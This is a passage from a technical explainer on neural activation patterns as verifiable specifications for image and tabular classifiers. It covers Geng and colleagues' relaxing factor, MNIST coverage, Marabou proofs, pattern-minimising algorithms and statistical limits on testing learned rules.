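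A lower δ relaxes the requirement for including a neuron, which adds conditions to the pattern, so the region of inputs that satisfy it can only shrink. Geng and colleagues call δ a "relaxing factor" and describe a move from 1.00 to 0.99 as slightly relaxing the NAP. This wording is easy to misread because the resulting pattern is stricter, usually with higher precision and lower recall.

The algorithm can return a pattern that doesn't meet the paper's own definition. A NAP is δ-relaxed if at least a share δ of the class satisfies the whole pattern, which at δ = 0.8 means eight of the ten red points. Here only seven do, because the algorithm checks each neuron separately. Both neuron 1 and neuron 6 pass, but neuron 1 has two exceptions and neuron 6 has a different one, so the whole pattern excludes three points. Dropping either neuron would satisfy the definition, with nine points left without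 neuron 1 and eight without neuron 6. To choose between such options, an algorithm would have to consider which exceptions occur together. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is approximate and leave more precise ones to future work.

With hundreds of neurons, the exceptions can add up to far more. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the digit-1 NAP at δ = 0.99 fixes 745 neurons in a network with four layers of 256. Each of these neurons may deviate from the pattern on up to 1% of the training images. If each did so on the full 1%, independently of the others, only about 0.06% of the images would satisfy the whole pattern. The measured share was 75%, which is far higher than 0.06% but still well below the 99% that the definition requires. Many neurons must therefore have fewer exceptions than the rule allows, or the exceptions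 must fall mostly on the same unusual images.

The definition and the algorithm agree at δ = 1. If all training images of a class put each neuron in the pattern in the same state, they all satisfy the whole pattern.

### How much of the test set the patterns cover

MNIST has 10,000 test images, of which 1,135 show a 1. The 2023 paper reports how many test images of each digit satisfy that digit's pattern, and how many images of other digits do. The last two columns of this table give the totals of these counts across all ten patterns.

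| δ | 1s that satisfy the digit-1 pattern | Other digits that satisfy it | Images that satisfy their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

For the digit 1, lowering δ from 1.00 to 0.99 removes all eight wrong matches but also removes 165 correct ones. Lowering it to 0.90 has no further benefit on this test set, and the pattern then matches only 11% of the 1s, although the definition suggests about 90%. Some digits have an even lower match rate at 0.90, such as 5, where only 24 of the 892 test images satisfy the pattern.

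The paper's figure of 84% is the coverage for the digit 1 alone at δ = 0.99 (959 of 1,135), though the abstract describes it as 84% of the data on MNIST. Coverage for the other nine digits ranges from 71% to 82%, and coverage for all digits together is 78%. The digit 1 may be easier to cover, since Geng and colleagues also found that images of 1s resemble each other more than images of other digits do.

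The 2024 follow-up by Geng and colleagues reports lower test coverage for what should be the same patterns. Coverage is 70% for the digit 1, compared with 84% in 2023, and 72% for the digit 0, compared with 79%. The follow-up describes its pattern sizes as consistent with the earlier work but doesn't explain the difference in coverage. One possible reason is that the 2023 experiments used two MNIST networks, and it is unclear which one the coverage table describes. Until this is resolved, it is safer to treat coverage for the digit 1 as between 70% and 84%.

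Some of the wrong matches may be errors in the data rather than in the patterns. In an appendix, Geng and colleagues show test images that satisfy the pattern of a digit other than their label, including a "7" that satisfies the pattern for 1. They argue that a person would often agree with the network over the label. The paper's opening figure shows a similar "7" and describes the digit-1 pattern it satisfies as verified. But no test image of another digit satisfies the digit-1 pattern at 0.99, the only one the paper reports as proved, so the image probably satisfies the pattern at 1.00 instead.

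### Proving the digit-1 pattern

To prove that the digit-1 pattern implies its class, Geng and colleagues used Marabou to search for an image that satisfies the pattern but gets a different label. High coverage and few wrong matches on test images don't prove this. They ran a separate search for each of the nine other digits, with a ten-minute limit on MNIST problems. To make the search easier, they replaced the ReLU function of each neuron that must be on with an equation setting its output equal to its input.

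They first tried a neighborhood with ε = 0.2 around their example image, without a pattern. Marabou found images that the network labels as 0, 2 and 8, and ran out of time on the other six digits. When they added the digit-1 pattern at δ = 1.00, Marabou ruled out the labels 3 and 6, found counterexamples for 0, 2, 8 and 9, and ran out of time on the other three. The counterexample for 9 also lies in the plain neighborhood, where Marabou had run out of time looking for one, so adding the pattern can speed up the search for errors as well as for proofs.

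At δ = 0.99, Marabou ruled out all nine other labels, even at ε = 1, which allows any image because pixel values range from 0 to 1. The network therefore predicts 1 for every valid image that satisfies this pattern. The 2023 paper reports such a proof only for the digit 1. As far as Geng and colleagues know, no earlier specification for MNIST covered a substantial share of the test images.

The 2022 preprint by Geng and colleagues calls the pattern a "candidate" machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, and the published version calls it a "reasonable" one. "Candidate" seems more accurate. The paper reports that 176 of the 1,135 test images of 1s don't satisfy the pattern, and the contract doesn't cover how the network labels them. Any meaningless image that produces the right neuron states also satisfies the pattern, and the proof guarantees that the network will label it as a 1.

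### Checking that no image fits two digits

Geng and colleagues also tested a property they call non-ambiguity, which requires that no input satisfies the patterns of two different classes:

for all inputs X and all classes i ≠ j: if X satisfies the pattern for i, then X does not satisfy the pattern for j.

The formula in the 2022 preprint seems to lack the word "not", which would reverse its meaning. The easiest way for the property to hold is for some neuron to be on in one pattern and off in the other, because a neuron can't be both on and off for the same input. Both versions of the paper mistakenly state that the property fails in this case. In the six-neuron example, neurons 4 and 5 each differ in this way, so either one is enough to show that the property holds. If two patterns have no such neuron, a solver has to search for an input that satisfies both.

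At δ = 0.99, the researchers proved non-ambiguity for every pair of digits, partly from such clashes and partly with Marabou. At δ = 1.00, they could construct an input for every pair that satisfies both patterns. The network predicts only one digit for each input, so at least one pattern in each pair fails to imply its class. This means at most one of the ten patterns at δ = 1.00 can imply its class, which the paper doesn't mention. Yet about 98% of the matches between these patterns and test images were with the right digit.

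The patterns at δ = 1.00 overlap so easily because they have most of their conditions in common. An appendix shows that for each digit, another digit's pattern fixes at least 93% of the same neurons. These shared neurons must be in the same state in both patterns, since otherwise no input could satisfy both. Most of the neurons in the two patterns therefore don't distinguish the two digits, like neuron 3 in the small example.

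Non-ambiguity is weaker than a proof that each pattern implies its class. If all ten patterns implied their classes, no input could satisfy two of them. But even when no input satisfies two patterns, the network can still misclassify inputs that satisfy one.

### Combining patterns with neighborhoods

If a solver can't prove a contract for a whole pattern, the researcher can restrict the contract to inputs that lie within ε of a known image and also satisfy the pattern for that image's class. Geng and colleagues tried this on seven MNIST images from the 2021 competition, all of which were known to fail local robustness. With nine wrong labels per image, each setting required 63 searches.

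| Setting | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05, δ = 1.00 | 33 | 10 | 20 |
| ε = 0.3, δ = 0.99 | 57 | 1 | 5 |

The researchers ruled out every wrong label for six of the seven images at ε = 0.3. They describe this ε as an order of magnitude beyond the competition's 0.05, although it is only six times as large. They also report that they could prove all seven images at ε = 0.05 with δ = 0.99.

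All five timeouts and the one counterexample come from the seventh image, which shows a 9. The counterexample satisfies the digit-9 pattern at δ = 0.99, but the network labels it as a 4, so the pattern alone doesn't imply the prediction 9. The success with the digit 1 therefore doesn't extend to every digit at this threshold, even though the patterns at 0.99 passed the non-ambiguity test.

Geng and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, using a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons. No pattern exists here at δ = 1.00, so they used lower thresholds. They again took seven images for which local robustness was known to fail, but checked only one wrong label for each, the next class in the dataset's numbering. The time limit was 30 minutes. The table shows the number of images for which they ruled out that label.

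| ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 63 searches, 29 ended in a proof, 30 in a counterexample and four in a timeout. Two of the timeouts, at ε = 0.024 and δ = 0.95, don't matter, because Marabou proved the same contracts for the larger neighborhoods at ε = 0.12. One image had a counterexample in all nine settings. At ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.90, the counterexamples involve four classes, so the patterns for at least those classes don't imply the right prediction on their own.

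The abstract's claim of a "10 times larger" bound on CIFAR10 rests on the three successes at ε = 0.12. The paper adds that this makes the input space 10³⁰⁷² times bigger, because each image has 3,072 values and the range of each grows tenfold. That figure counts the whole neighborhood, but the proof covers only the inputs in it that satisfy the pattern. The paper gives no coverage figures for the CIFAR10 patterns, and on MNIST a threshold of 0.90 excluded 92% of the test images. The definition also doesn't require the known image to satisfy the pattern. If few or no inputs near the image satisfy it, the contract is easy to prove and we learn little from it.

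These proofs also don't make the network more robust. It still misclassifies the same altered images as before, and the contract holds because those images don't satisfy the pattern. The patterns can be useful in operation, because a program can check the neuron states for each new image and accept the prediction only if the image satisfies a proved pattern. At δ = 0.99, however, the program would also reject the predictions for more than a fifth of ordinary test images.

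### Should a specification come from the network itself?

People can't write a specification of the digit 1 by hand, so Geng and colleagues argued in 2024 that it has to be learned too. They regard using a small neighborhood around each example as a simple but extremely overfitted way to learn it. Internal states are meant to let a specification cover some inputs beyond the known examples. Collecting them takes little extra computation, because the network already computes them whenever it makes a prediction.

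A pattern drawn from a network can't be an independent standard for that network. Human labels determine which images are counted, but which other inputs fall inside the region depends on the network's weights. A contract may therefore describe a mistake, as it did for the 1s that Gopinath and colleagues' network misclassified as 2s. A neighborhood is much smaller, but its boundary doesn't depend on the network, so a badly trained network can fail the test.

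A NAP is also tied to one network. After retraining, neuron 12 may respond to something else, so the researcher has to count activations again and repeat every proof. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) contrasts NAPs with the specifications from its own tool, SpecTRA, which uses existing reference algorithms to derive specifications for networks in computer systems. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and engineers can check them against what they know about the task. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications directly from data and describes the NAP method as one of the early explorations of the problem.

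However, SpecTRA needs a reference algorithm, and the only ones for recognising handwritten digits are other trained networks. For tasks like that, a user can still use a proved NAP to identify inputs for which the network is guaranteed to give a particular answer.

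## Removing neurons the specification does not need

The digit-1 pattern that Geng and colleagues proved in 2023 fixes the states of 745 neurons, and 16% to 30% of the test images of 1s violate at least one of these conditions. The proof may not need all 745. If a solver can still prove the contract after a researcher drops some neurons from the pattern, the specification covers more inputs and is just as certain.

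### Minimal and smallest patterns

Dropping a condition from a pattern can enlarge its region but never shrink it, because every input that satisfied the longer pattern also satisfies the shorter one. The larger region may contain a counterexample that the smaller one excluded. Adding conditions to a pattern that implies the postcondition therefore preserves the implication, and dropping conditions from a pattern that does not imply the postcondition cannot make that pattern imply it. All the methods below rely on this property, called monotonicity.

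Geng and colleagues use it in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, which they posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They write 1 for a neuron that must be on, 0 for one that must be off and \* for one that the pattern leaves out. A pattern is coarser than another if it results from replacing some of the other's 1s and 0s with \*. For example, ⟨1, \*, \*, \*⟩ is coarser than ⟨1, 0, \*, \*⟩. This is only a partial order, since neither ⟨1, 0, \*, \*⟩ nor ⟨\*, \*, 1, \*⟩ is coarser than the other.

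A valid pattern is minimal if every coarser pattern fails. It need not be the smallest valid pattern, as the small network from the first section shows. On the input (1, −1), its neurons N₁₁, N₁₂, N₂₁ and N₂₂ are in the states ⟨1, 0, 1, 0⟩. Keeping or dropping each of these four conditions gives 16 patterns, ten of which imply class 1. Two of the ten are minimal:

- "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off", with a support of 25% on a disc centered at the origin
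- "N₂₁ on", with a support of about 44%

Neither can lose a condition, but one is half as long as the other and covers far more.

One way to guarantee finding the smallest pattern is to test each condition alone, then every pair, and so on. Geng and colleagues call this method Refine. With n neurons it may need 2ⁿ − 1 solver calls, which is more than 10²²⁴ for the 745-neuron pattern. Practical methods therefore look for a minimal pattern, even though a smaller one may exist.

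### Freeing whole layers first

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues described the earliest of these methods as an alternative to decision trees. The method starts from one input X whose output satisfies the postcondition P.

```
pattern ← the on/off state of every neuron on input X
if the solver finds a counterexample to "pattern implies P":
    return "pattern and P"
for each hidden layer, from the last to the first:
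    drop all of the layer's conditions
    if the solver finds a counterexample:
        restore the layer's conditions      (this is the critical layer)
        for each neuron in the layer:
            drop its condition
            restore it if the solver finds a counterexample
        return pattern
```

If the initial check fails, the method returns the input property from the first section, which adds P as a condition on the region's linear output. Otherwise it removes neurons from the pattern, working backwards through the layers so that the pattern stays closed. A pattern that fixes a neuron in layer 2 must also fix all the neurons in layer 1 that feed it, so the method must remove the layer 2 neuron before those in layer 1.

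For the input (1, −1) and class 1, the method makes five solver calls.

| Pattern tested | Result |
|---|---|
| N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off, N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off | proved |
| N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off | proved |
| no conditions | fails at (0, 1), which is in class 2 |
| N₁₂ off | fails at (−1, 0), where the outputs tie |
| N₁₁ on | fails at (4, 3), which is in class 2 |

Layer 1 is therefore the critical layer, and the method returns "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off". The printed algorithm stops before testing layer 1, but this looks like a mistake because the paper's worked example includes that test.

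Gopinath and colleagues give n + m as the maximum number of solver calls, where n is the number of layers and m is the number of neurons in the widest layer. For their MNIST network of ten layers with ten neurons each, the maximum is 20 calls, compared with about 10³⁰ possible patterns. The example takes five calls rather than 2 + 2 = 4 because the initial check adds one.

The result is minimal only among closed patterns. The method can't find "N₂₁ on", which covers more inputs, because it drops layer 2 before it tries removing any neurons from layer 1. Starting from a single input also leaves every neuron before the critical layer fixed, which helps explain why some of the MNIST input properties covered so few images.

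### Coarsen

Geng and colleagues instead start from the class pattern that the counting rule produces and allow any neuron to be removed. Their simplest algorithm is Coarsen.

```
pattern ← the class pattern from the counting rule
if the solver cannot prove it:
    return nothing
for each neuron in pattern:
    drop its condition
    restore it if the solver cannot prove the shorter pattern
return pattern
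```

After the initial check, the algorithm makes one solver call per neuron in the starting pattern. A single pass is enough because of monotonicity. Suppose the algorithm kept neuron 12 early on, when the pattern still had many other conditions, because dropping it would have let in a counterexample. Dropping neuron 12 from the shorter final pattern would still let in that counterexample, so the algorithm doesn't need to test it again.

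The minimal pattern that Coarsen finds depends on the order in which it tries to drop neurons. In the small network, starting with the first layer leads to "N₂₁ on", and starting with the last leads to "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off". The paper's pseudocode simply loops over the neurons. For better coverage, one could first try to drop the neurons that exclude the most training images.

The guarantee of minimality also depends on the solver always reaching an answer. In the experiments, Geng and colleagues stopped each call to Marabou after five minutes and kept the neuron if the solver had not returned an answer. The returned pattern is still proved, but it may contain neurons that a longer run would have removed. The results tables don't separate these neurons from those kept because Marabou found a counterexample.

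### Dropping neurons at random

Making one call per neuron is slow if most neurons are unnecessary. The sampling variant, StochCoarsen, tries to drop many neurons at once. It needs a target size s and a probability θ of keeping each neuron.

```
kept ← all neurons in the class pattern, once the solver has proved it
while kept has more than s neurons:
    sample ← a random selection that includes each neuron in kept
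             with probability θ
    if the solver proves the pattern on sample:
        kept ← sample
return the pattern on kept
```

Suppose that some valid pattern has s neurons. A random sample includes all of them with probability θˢ, and the solver can then prove the sampled pattern. A fixed θ works badly for large patterns. With θ = 0.9 and s = 480, the probability is about 10⁻²². Geng and colleagues therefore set θ = e^(−1/s), which makes the probability e⁻¹, or about 37%, whatever the size of s. Following an analysis that Liang, Tripp and Naik published in 2011 for ordinary programs, they derive an upper bound on the expected number of calls,

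e · s · ln n + s + 1,

where n is the number of neurons at the start. For a fixed s, this grows only with the logarithm of n.

Nobody knows s in advance, so the algorithm adjusts θ as it runs to try to keep the success rate near 37%. After a proof, it lowers θ and drops more neurons on the next attempt. After a failure, it raises θ.

The bound is useful only if s is a small fraction of n. For one of the MNIST patterns below, n is 751 and Coarsen's result has 480 neurons. With these numbers, the bound is about 9,100 calls, twelve times as many as Coarsen needs, but StochCoarsen used only 33 calls. One likely reason for the gap is that the analysis counts only the samples that contain one particular valid pattern, while a large network may have many valid patterns.

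Geng and colleagues claim that StochCoarsen guarantees a minimal pattern, but the experiments can't have established that. Showing that a neuron can't be dropped from a pattern requires a counterexample that violates only that neuron's condition and satisfies all the others, so each counterexample can do this for only one neuron. The pattern from the 33 calls has 532 neurons, so proving it minimal would take at least 532 counterexamples, unless one already knew that no smaller pattern was valid. Running Coarsen on the result would determine whether any neurons can still be dropped, and would bring the total to about 565 calls.

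### Guessing neurons from adversarial examples

The third algorithm, OptAdvPrune, does not call the solver until it has a complete guess. It uses adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the network misclassifies. Standard attack programs can generate these far faster than a solver can complete a proof.

```
kept ← no neurons
for each training input:
    attack ← an altered copy that the network misclassifies
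    for each neuron in the class pattern:
        if its state on attack differs from the pattern:
            add it to kept
ask the solver to prove the pattern on kept
```

A valid pattern must exclude every misclassified input. Suppose an adversarial example puts four neurons in the states ⟨1, 0, 1, 0⟩ and the pattern ⟨1, 0, \*, 1⟩ is valid. The two differ only on the fourth neuron, so dropping that neuron would make the pattern match the adversarial example. If the valid pattern is ⟨1, 1, \*, 1⟩ instead, they differ on the second and fourth neurons. At least one of these must stay, but we can't tell which from this example, so OptAdvPrune keeps both.

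The method may therefore keep neurons that the proof doesn't need. It may also miss some that the proof does need, because a pattern that excludes the adversarial examples it generated may still allow others. The pattern is only a guess until the solver proves it. If the proof fails, Geng and colleagues generate more adversarial examples and try again, or use the guess as a starting point for one of the other algorithms.

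### How much the patterns shrink

Geng and colleagues tested the algorithms on a network with four layers of 32 neurons each, which classifies tumors in the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset, and on the MNIST network with four layers of 256. The table shows one class from each network. The volume column gives the estimated size of the region relative to the starting pattern.

| Class | Method | Neurons | Solver calls | Test coverage | Volume |
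|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer data, label 0 | Counting rule | 102 | 1 | 81.40% | 1 |
| | Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.35% | 10⁵ |
| | StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.34% | 10³ |
| | OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89.37% | 10² |
| MNIST, digit 0 | Counting rule | 751 | 1 | 71.51% | 1 |
| | Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.78% | 10⁸ |
| | StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.01% | 10⁵ |
| | OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.32% | 10² |

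The other classes give similar results. Coarsen cut the pattern for the second cancer label from 93 neurons to 32, the one for the digit 1 from 745 to 491, and the one for the digit 4 from 712 to 506. The cancer test set seems to be small. The coverage figures for the counting rule and Coarsen fit 43 cases for label 0 and 71 for label 1, so Coarsen's gain would be six cases for label 0 and ten for label 1. But the label 0 figures for the other two methods don't correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 43.

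The MNIST gain is more impressive. In 2023, Marabou could prove the digit-1 pattern only at δ = 0.99, where the pattern covered far fewer test images than at δ = 1.00. Coarsen's shortened pattern covers 98.59% of them and has also been proved, so proving a pattern no longer means losing much coverage. The shortened pattern still has conditions on 491 neurons, nearly half of the network's total.

The papers report the number of solver calls but not running times. With the limit of five minutes per call, Coarsen's 751 calls for the digit 0 could take up to about 63 hours, and StochCoarsen's 33 calls under three. The choice between them depends on whether Coarsen's additional five or six percentage points of coverage justify the longer running time. On MNIST, OptAdvPrune needed 15 to 21 calls, not many fewer than StochCoarsen, and covered much less. The text describes OptAdvPrune's coverage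 as about 5% below the baseline, but in the results table it is above the baseline for all three digits.

The results for the remaining digits are doubtful. In the 2024 version by Geng and colleagues, the appendix entries for the digits 2, 3 and 5 and those for 7, 8 and 9 both repeat the entries for 0, 1 and 4 almost exactly. The 2023 experiments also produced a counterexample to the digit-9 pattern at δ = 0.99. If the network was the same, Coarsen should have stopped at its initial check for that digit, yet the appendix lists a pattern with 506 neurons.

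### How the volume is estimated

Computing the exact volume of a pattern's region is at least NP-hard, so Geng and colleagues approximate the region by a box. Among the training inputs in the region, they choose as an anchor the one whose greatest distance to the others is smallest. For each input dimension, such as one pixel, they then use binary search to find how far they can move up and down from the anchor along that dimension alone before leaving the region. The distance between the two limits is the length of the box's side in that dimension, and multiplying these lengths gives the volume.

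The box can be much too large because the method checks only one dimension at a time. For example, if the region is a diamond in the plane with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), the method starts from the center, finds limits of −1 and 1 in both dimensions, and returns a square with twice the diamond's area. In ten dimensions, the box would have about 3.6 million times the volume of the corresponding shape. The box can also be too small if the region continues beyond it elsewhere. Comparing two patterns may cancel some of this error, but is not guaranteed to.

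The large factors also reflect the number of dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a box's volume grows by a factor of 10⁸ if each side grows by 2.4%. For the cancer data, which have 30 features, a factor of 10⁵ means that each side grows by 47% on average. Test coverage is the better measure of progress, since it counts inputs that someone might give the network.

### The "weak left" example

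For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, a drawing of the region shows what each step adds. In the 2024 version, Geng and colleagues map a head-on encounter in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and mark the irregularly shaped area where the network advises "weak left". They then compare how much of that area different specifications cover.

| Specification | Share of the "weak left" area |
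|---|---|
| Local neighborhoods around three reference points | 4.23% |
| A separate NAP for each point and its neighborhood | 7.64% |
| One NAP learned from the three points together | 10.61% |
| One NAP learned from the whole area | 26.36% |
| The same NAP after coarsening | 32.43% |

One shared NAP covers more than three separate ones do because it keeps only the neurons that are in the same state for all three points, and so has fewer conditions. The largest gain, almost 16 percentage points, comes from using data from the whole area. Coarsening adds about six more points, but two thirds of the area remains uncovered, possibly because the region a single NAP describes is the wrong shape.

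The published version by Geng and colleagues gives different numbers, with coarsening a few neurons raising coverage from 21.37% to 54.43% "of the total area". It doesn't explain how these numbers relate to the earlier ones, so it is unclear how much coarsening helps even in this example.

### Does a minimal pattern identify causes?

Geng and colleagues hope that minimal patterns also reveal which neurons make a network's predictions robust. They call these neurons essential, but their definition is ambiguous. They describe an essential neuron as one that can't be dropped in any minimal pattern, which suggests that it must appear in every minimal pattern. Their formula instead includes every neuron that appears in at least one. In the small network, the two minimal patterns for the input (1, −1) share no neurons, so the stricter reading gives no essential neurons and the formula gives three.

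The cancer network shows the same problem. For label 0, the OptAdvPrune pattern contains only 25 of the 31 neurons in Coarsen's pattern, and Marabou proved both patterns. The OptAdvPrune pattern therefore contains a minimal pattern without the other six neurons. The same is true for label 1, where seven of Coarsen's 32 neurons are missing. The missing neurons are necessary within Coarsen's pattern, but the network's prediction can be proved without fixing them. Their absence also contradicts the paper's claim that OptAdvPrune gives an upper bound on the set of essential neurons. Once the solver has proved an OptAdvPrune pattern, the pattern's size is an upper bound only on the size of the smallest valid pattern.

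A neuron can belong to a minimal pattern without affecting the output. Suppose we add to the small network a neuron N₂₃ that computes the same value as N₂₁ but has no connection to the outputs. Whenever N₂₃ is on, N₂₁ is on too, so "N₂₃ on" implies class 1. This pattern is minimal because its only condition can't be removed. But changing the value of N₂₃ would never change the prediction.

The solver can't detect this because it searches over inputs and lets all the neurons respond. To test whether a neuron causes a prediction, a researcher would have to change that neuron's value while keeping the input fixed, and see whether the output changes. In the abstract, Geng and colleagues write of "potential causal links", which fairly describes what the method can suggest. In the related work section of the published paper, they go further and claim to have established "verified causal links between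 neurons and predictions". Marabou verified only that certain neuron states are sufficient for a prediction. VGG-19, an image network, was too large for the solver, so OptAdvPrune's list of its essential neurons lacks even that verification.

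## Testing a learned rule on unseen data

Many networks are too large for a solver, and even on a small one it can't check rules about correctness. Researchers can instead test a rule on held-out data, meaning inputs they didn't use to learn or select it. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues proposed a weaker contract for such cases. The postcondition P no longer has to hold for every input X that satisfies the pattern σ, only with at least some chosen probability τ (tau):

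Pr[ P(F(X)) given σ(X) ] ≥ τ.

This probability is the rule's precision over all the inputs the network will receive, and the rule's precision on a test set estimates it. A test also gives the rule's recall, which is the share of inputs satisfying the postcondition that also match the pattern.

### Why perfect training precision proves nothing

Prophecy's rules always have 100% precision on the training inputs, because the tool discards every rule that doesn't. This would be true even if each training image were labeled by tossing a coin, since a decision tree that splits on thresholds could keep splitting until every leaf held images with only one label. The resulting rules would be right about half the time on new images.

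Formica and colleagues collected results that show how much precision real rules lose on unseen data. Their own rules had an average test precision of 99.63% on MNIST and 99.37% on the lymphoma images, with average recall of 60.30% and 46.08%. They compared these figures with those from the original study of the method, in which Gopinath's team used Boeing's runway network and an object detector for self-driving cars. Average test precision in that study was only about 77% for the runway network and 74% for the object detector, although all the rules were perfect on the training data.

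One runway rule, for images without skid marks, covered 60% of such images in the training data but none in the test data. Another, for images taken on the center line, had a test precision of 13.5%. The researchers had only 450 annotated runway images, compared with 60,000 training images for MNIST, so some of these rules probably fitted coincidences in a small sample.

### Three MNIST rules

In their 2025 tool paper, Gopinath and colleagues report test results for three example rules from one MNIST network. All three rules have 100% precision on the training data.

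| Postcondition | Training support | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicts 2 | 917 | 15.66% | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| Correctly predicts 5 | 4,332 | 80.86% | 100% | 78.18% |
| Misclassifies the image | 54 | 50.29% | 80% | 30% |

The digit-5 rule is the most useful. Every test image that satisfied it was a 5 that the network recognised, and the rule covered more than three quarters of the 5s that the network recognised. A user could automatically accept the network's predictions for images that satisfy the rule and have a person check the others.

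The digit-2 rule applies to fewer than one in five of the 2s that the network recognises. At the printed precision of 94.66%, about one in 19 of the images that satisfy the rule violates the postcondition. That precision may be a misprint, because it doesn't match the F1 score in the same row of the paper's table. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so a precision of 94.66% would give 30.87%, but the printed score is 31.11%. That score requires a precision of about 99.4%, so the intended figure may have been 99.46%, which would result from one violation among 185 matching images.

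A user would treat the third rule as an alarm for mistakes. When it goes off, the network is wrong 80% of the time, but the rule misses 70% of the mistakes, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a prediction is right. The 80% precision is still impressive, because random alarms would have a precision equal to the network's error rate, which is usually a few percent at most on MNIST. However, the 80% may come from few test images. The smallest counts that fit the table are 12 mistakes among 15 alarms, out of 40 mistakes in total. With those counts, a 95% confidence interval for the precision would run from 52% to 96%.

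### How much a clean test can show

The digit-5 rule had no violations in the test, but this doesn't mean that it never fails. Suppose a rule's true violation rate is p. The chance that n independent matching inputs include no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the rate at which a clean result becomes unlikely, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true violation rate were above 3/n, the chance of a test with no violations would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95% upper limit.

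For example, 959 MNIST test images satisfied the digit-1 pattern that Geng and colleagues proved, and all of them were 1s. The upper limit on the share of matching images that show another digit is therefore 3/959, or about 0.3%. The solver's proof can't provide this limit because it covers what the network predicts, not what the image shows.

The digit-5 rule has a slightly weaker limit. The standard test set contains 892 images of a 5, so with a recall of 78.18%, at most 697 of them match the rule, and the limit is at least 0.43%. If a test finds one violation, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. For the digit-2 rule, the limit would be about 2.5%, assuming one violation among 185 images.

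A stricter limit of 0.1% would require 3,000 images that match the digit-2 rule, with no violations. Since fewer than 2% of all test images match it, the network would have to run on roughly 160,000 new images. If the postcondition is only about the predicted class, these images need no labels, because the network's output shows whether the rule holds. If it is about correctness, someone has to label every matching image.

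### When the limit doesn't apply

The calculation assumes that the test inputs are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the inputs in later use, and that the researcher fixed the rule before the test.

The lymphoma data show how the first two assumptions can fail. Formica and colleagues cut each of 374 microscope images into 1,376 overlapping patches. Patches from the same image resemble each other, so a thousand of them provide much less information about the next patient than a thousand patches from different patients would. The researchers also had no labels for individual patches, so they kept only those that an existing network classified with a score above 95%. The average precision of 99.37% is therefore weak evidence about patches with lower scores.

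A rule's precision can change even if it still flags the same share of mistakes and the same share of correct predictions. Suppose a network misclassifies 40 of 1,000 images, and an alarm rule flags 12 of the mistakes and 3 correct predictions, for a precision of 80%. On an easier batch with only 10 mistakes in 1,000 images, the same rule would flag about 3 mistakes and 3 correct predictions, for a precision of about 50%. A change in the images is harder to allow for. If a network trained on runway images receives pictures from a new airport, they may satisfy a pattern for reasons that never came up in the old data, and a larger sample of old pictures wouldn't show how the rule performs on the new ones.

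The third assumption fails if someone tests many rules and reports the best. A rule with a true violation rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of passing a test with 50 matching inputs without a violation. If a researcher tests 1,000 such rules, about 77 of them will look perfect. One remedy is to choose the rule first and then test it on fresh data. Formica and colleagues did this by choosing each rule for its training recall. Otherwise, the limit has to take into account the number of rules, m. Allowing each rule an error chance of 0.05/m instead of 0.05 raises the limit to

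(3 + ln m)/n.

Geng and colleagues tried four thresholds for each of ten digits, which makes 40 patterns. Accounting for selection among them raises the limit for the digit-1 pattern from 0.3% to 0.7%. Even for the nearly 45,000 patterns from the collision-avoidance network, the limit would be only about 13.7/n. Selection is therefore a manageable problem if researchers report how many rules they considered.

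A user who expects adversarial inputs needs a proof that the rule holds, because test data can't rule out rare failures and an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. A rule that fails for one input in a billion will pass any realistic test, but an attacker needs to find only one of those failures. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used the solver to check patterns from their small MNIST network and found counterexamples to some of them. These counterexamples were close to ordinary images and satisfied the same patterns, but got different labels.

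### Replacing the later layers with rules

In the 2019 shortcut experiment, Gopinath and colleagues tested unproven rules in practice by using rules from a pooling layer in place of the rest of an MNIST network. They learned the rules on training data, selected them on 5,000 validation images and measured the result on a separate test set, so the selection couldn't inflate the final accuracy.

The experiments used validation thresholds from 0.9 to 1.0. Lowering the threshold let in more rules, which saved more time but reduced accuracy further. At 0.98, the time saving was 22% and accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but errors rose by 70%, from 57 to 97 per 10,000 images. A rule that is right 98% of the time has an error rate of 2%, more than three times that of the full network.

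Some of the selected rules were probably also less precise than they appeared. A rule that matches 50 of the validation images passes the 0.98 threshold if it has at most one violation. A rule whose true precision is 95% still has a 28% chance of doing so. Rules proved by a solver would avoid the loss of accuracy, because they would always return the same prediction as the full network.

### Predicting mistakes at run time

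Rules about correctness can also serve as a monitor that warns users when a network's output is likely to be wrong. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) compared Prophecy with two other monitors in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*. Gopinath and Păsăreanu, two of the paper's four authors, also develop Prophecy.

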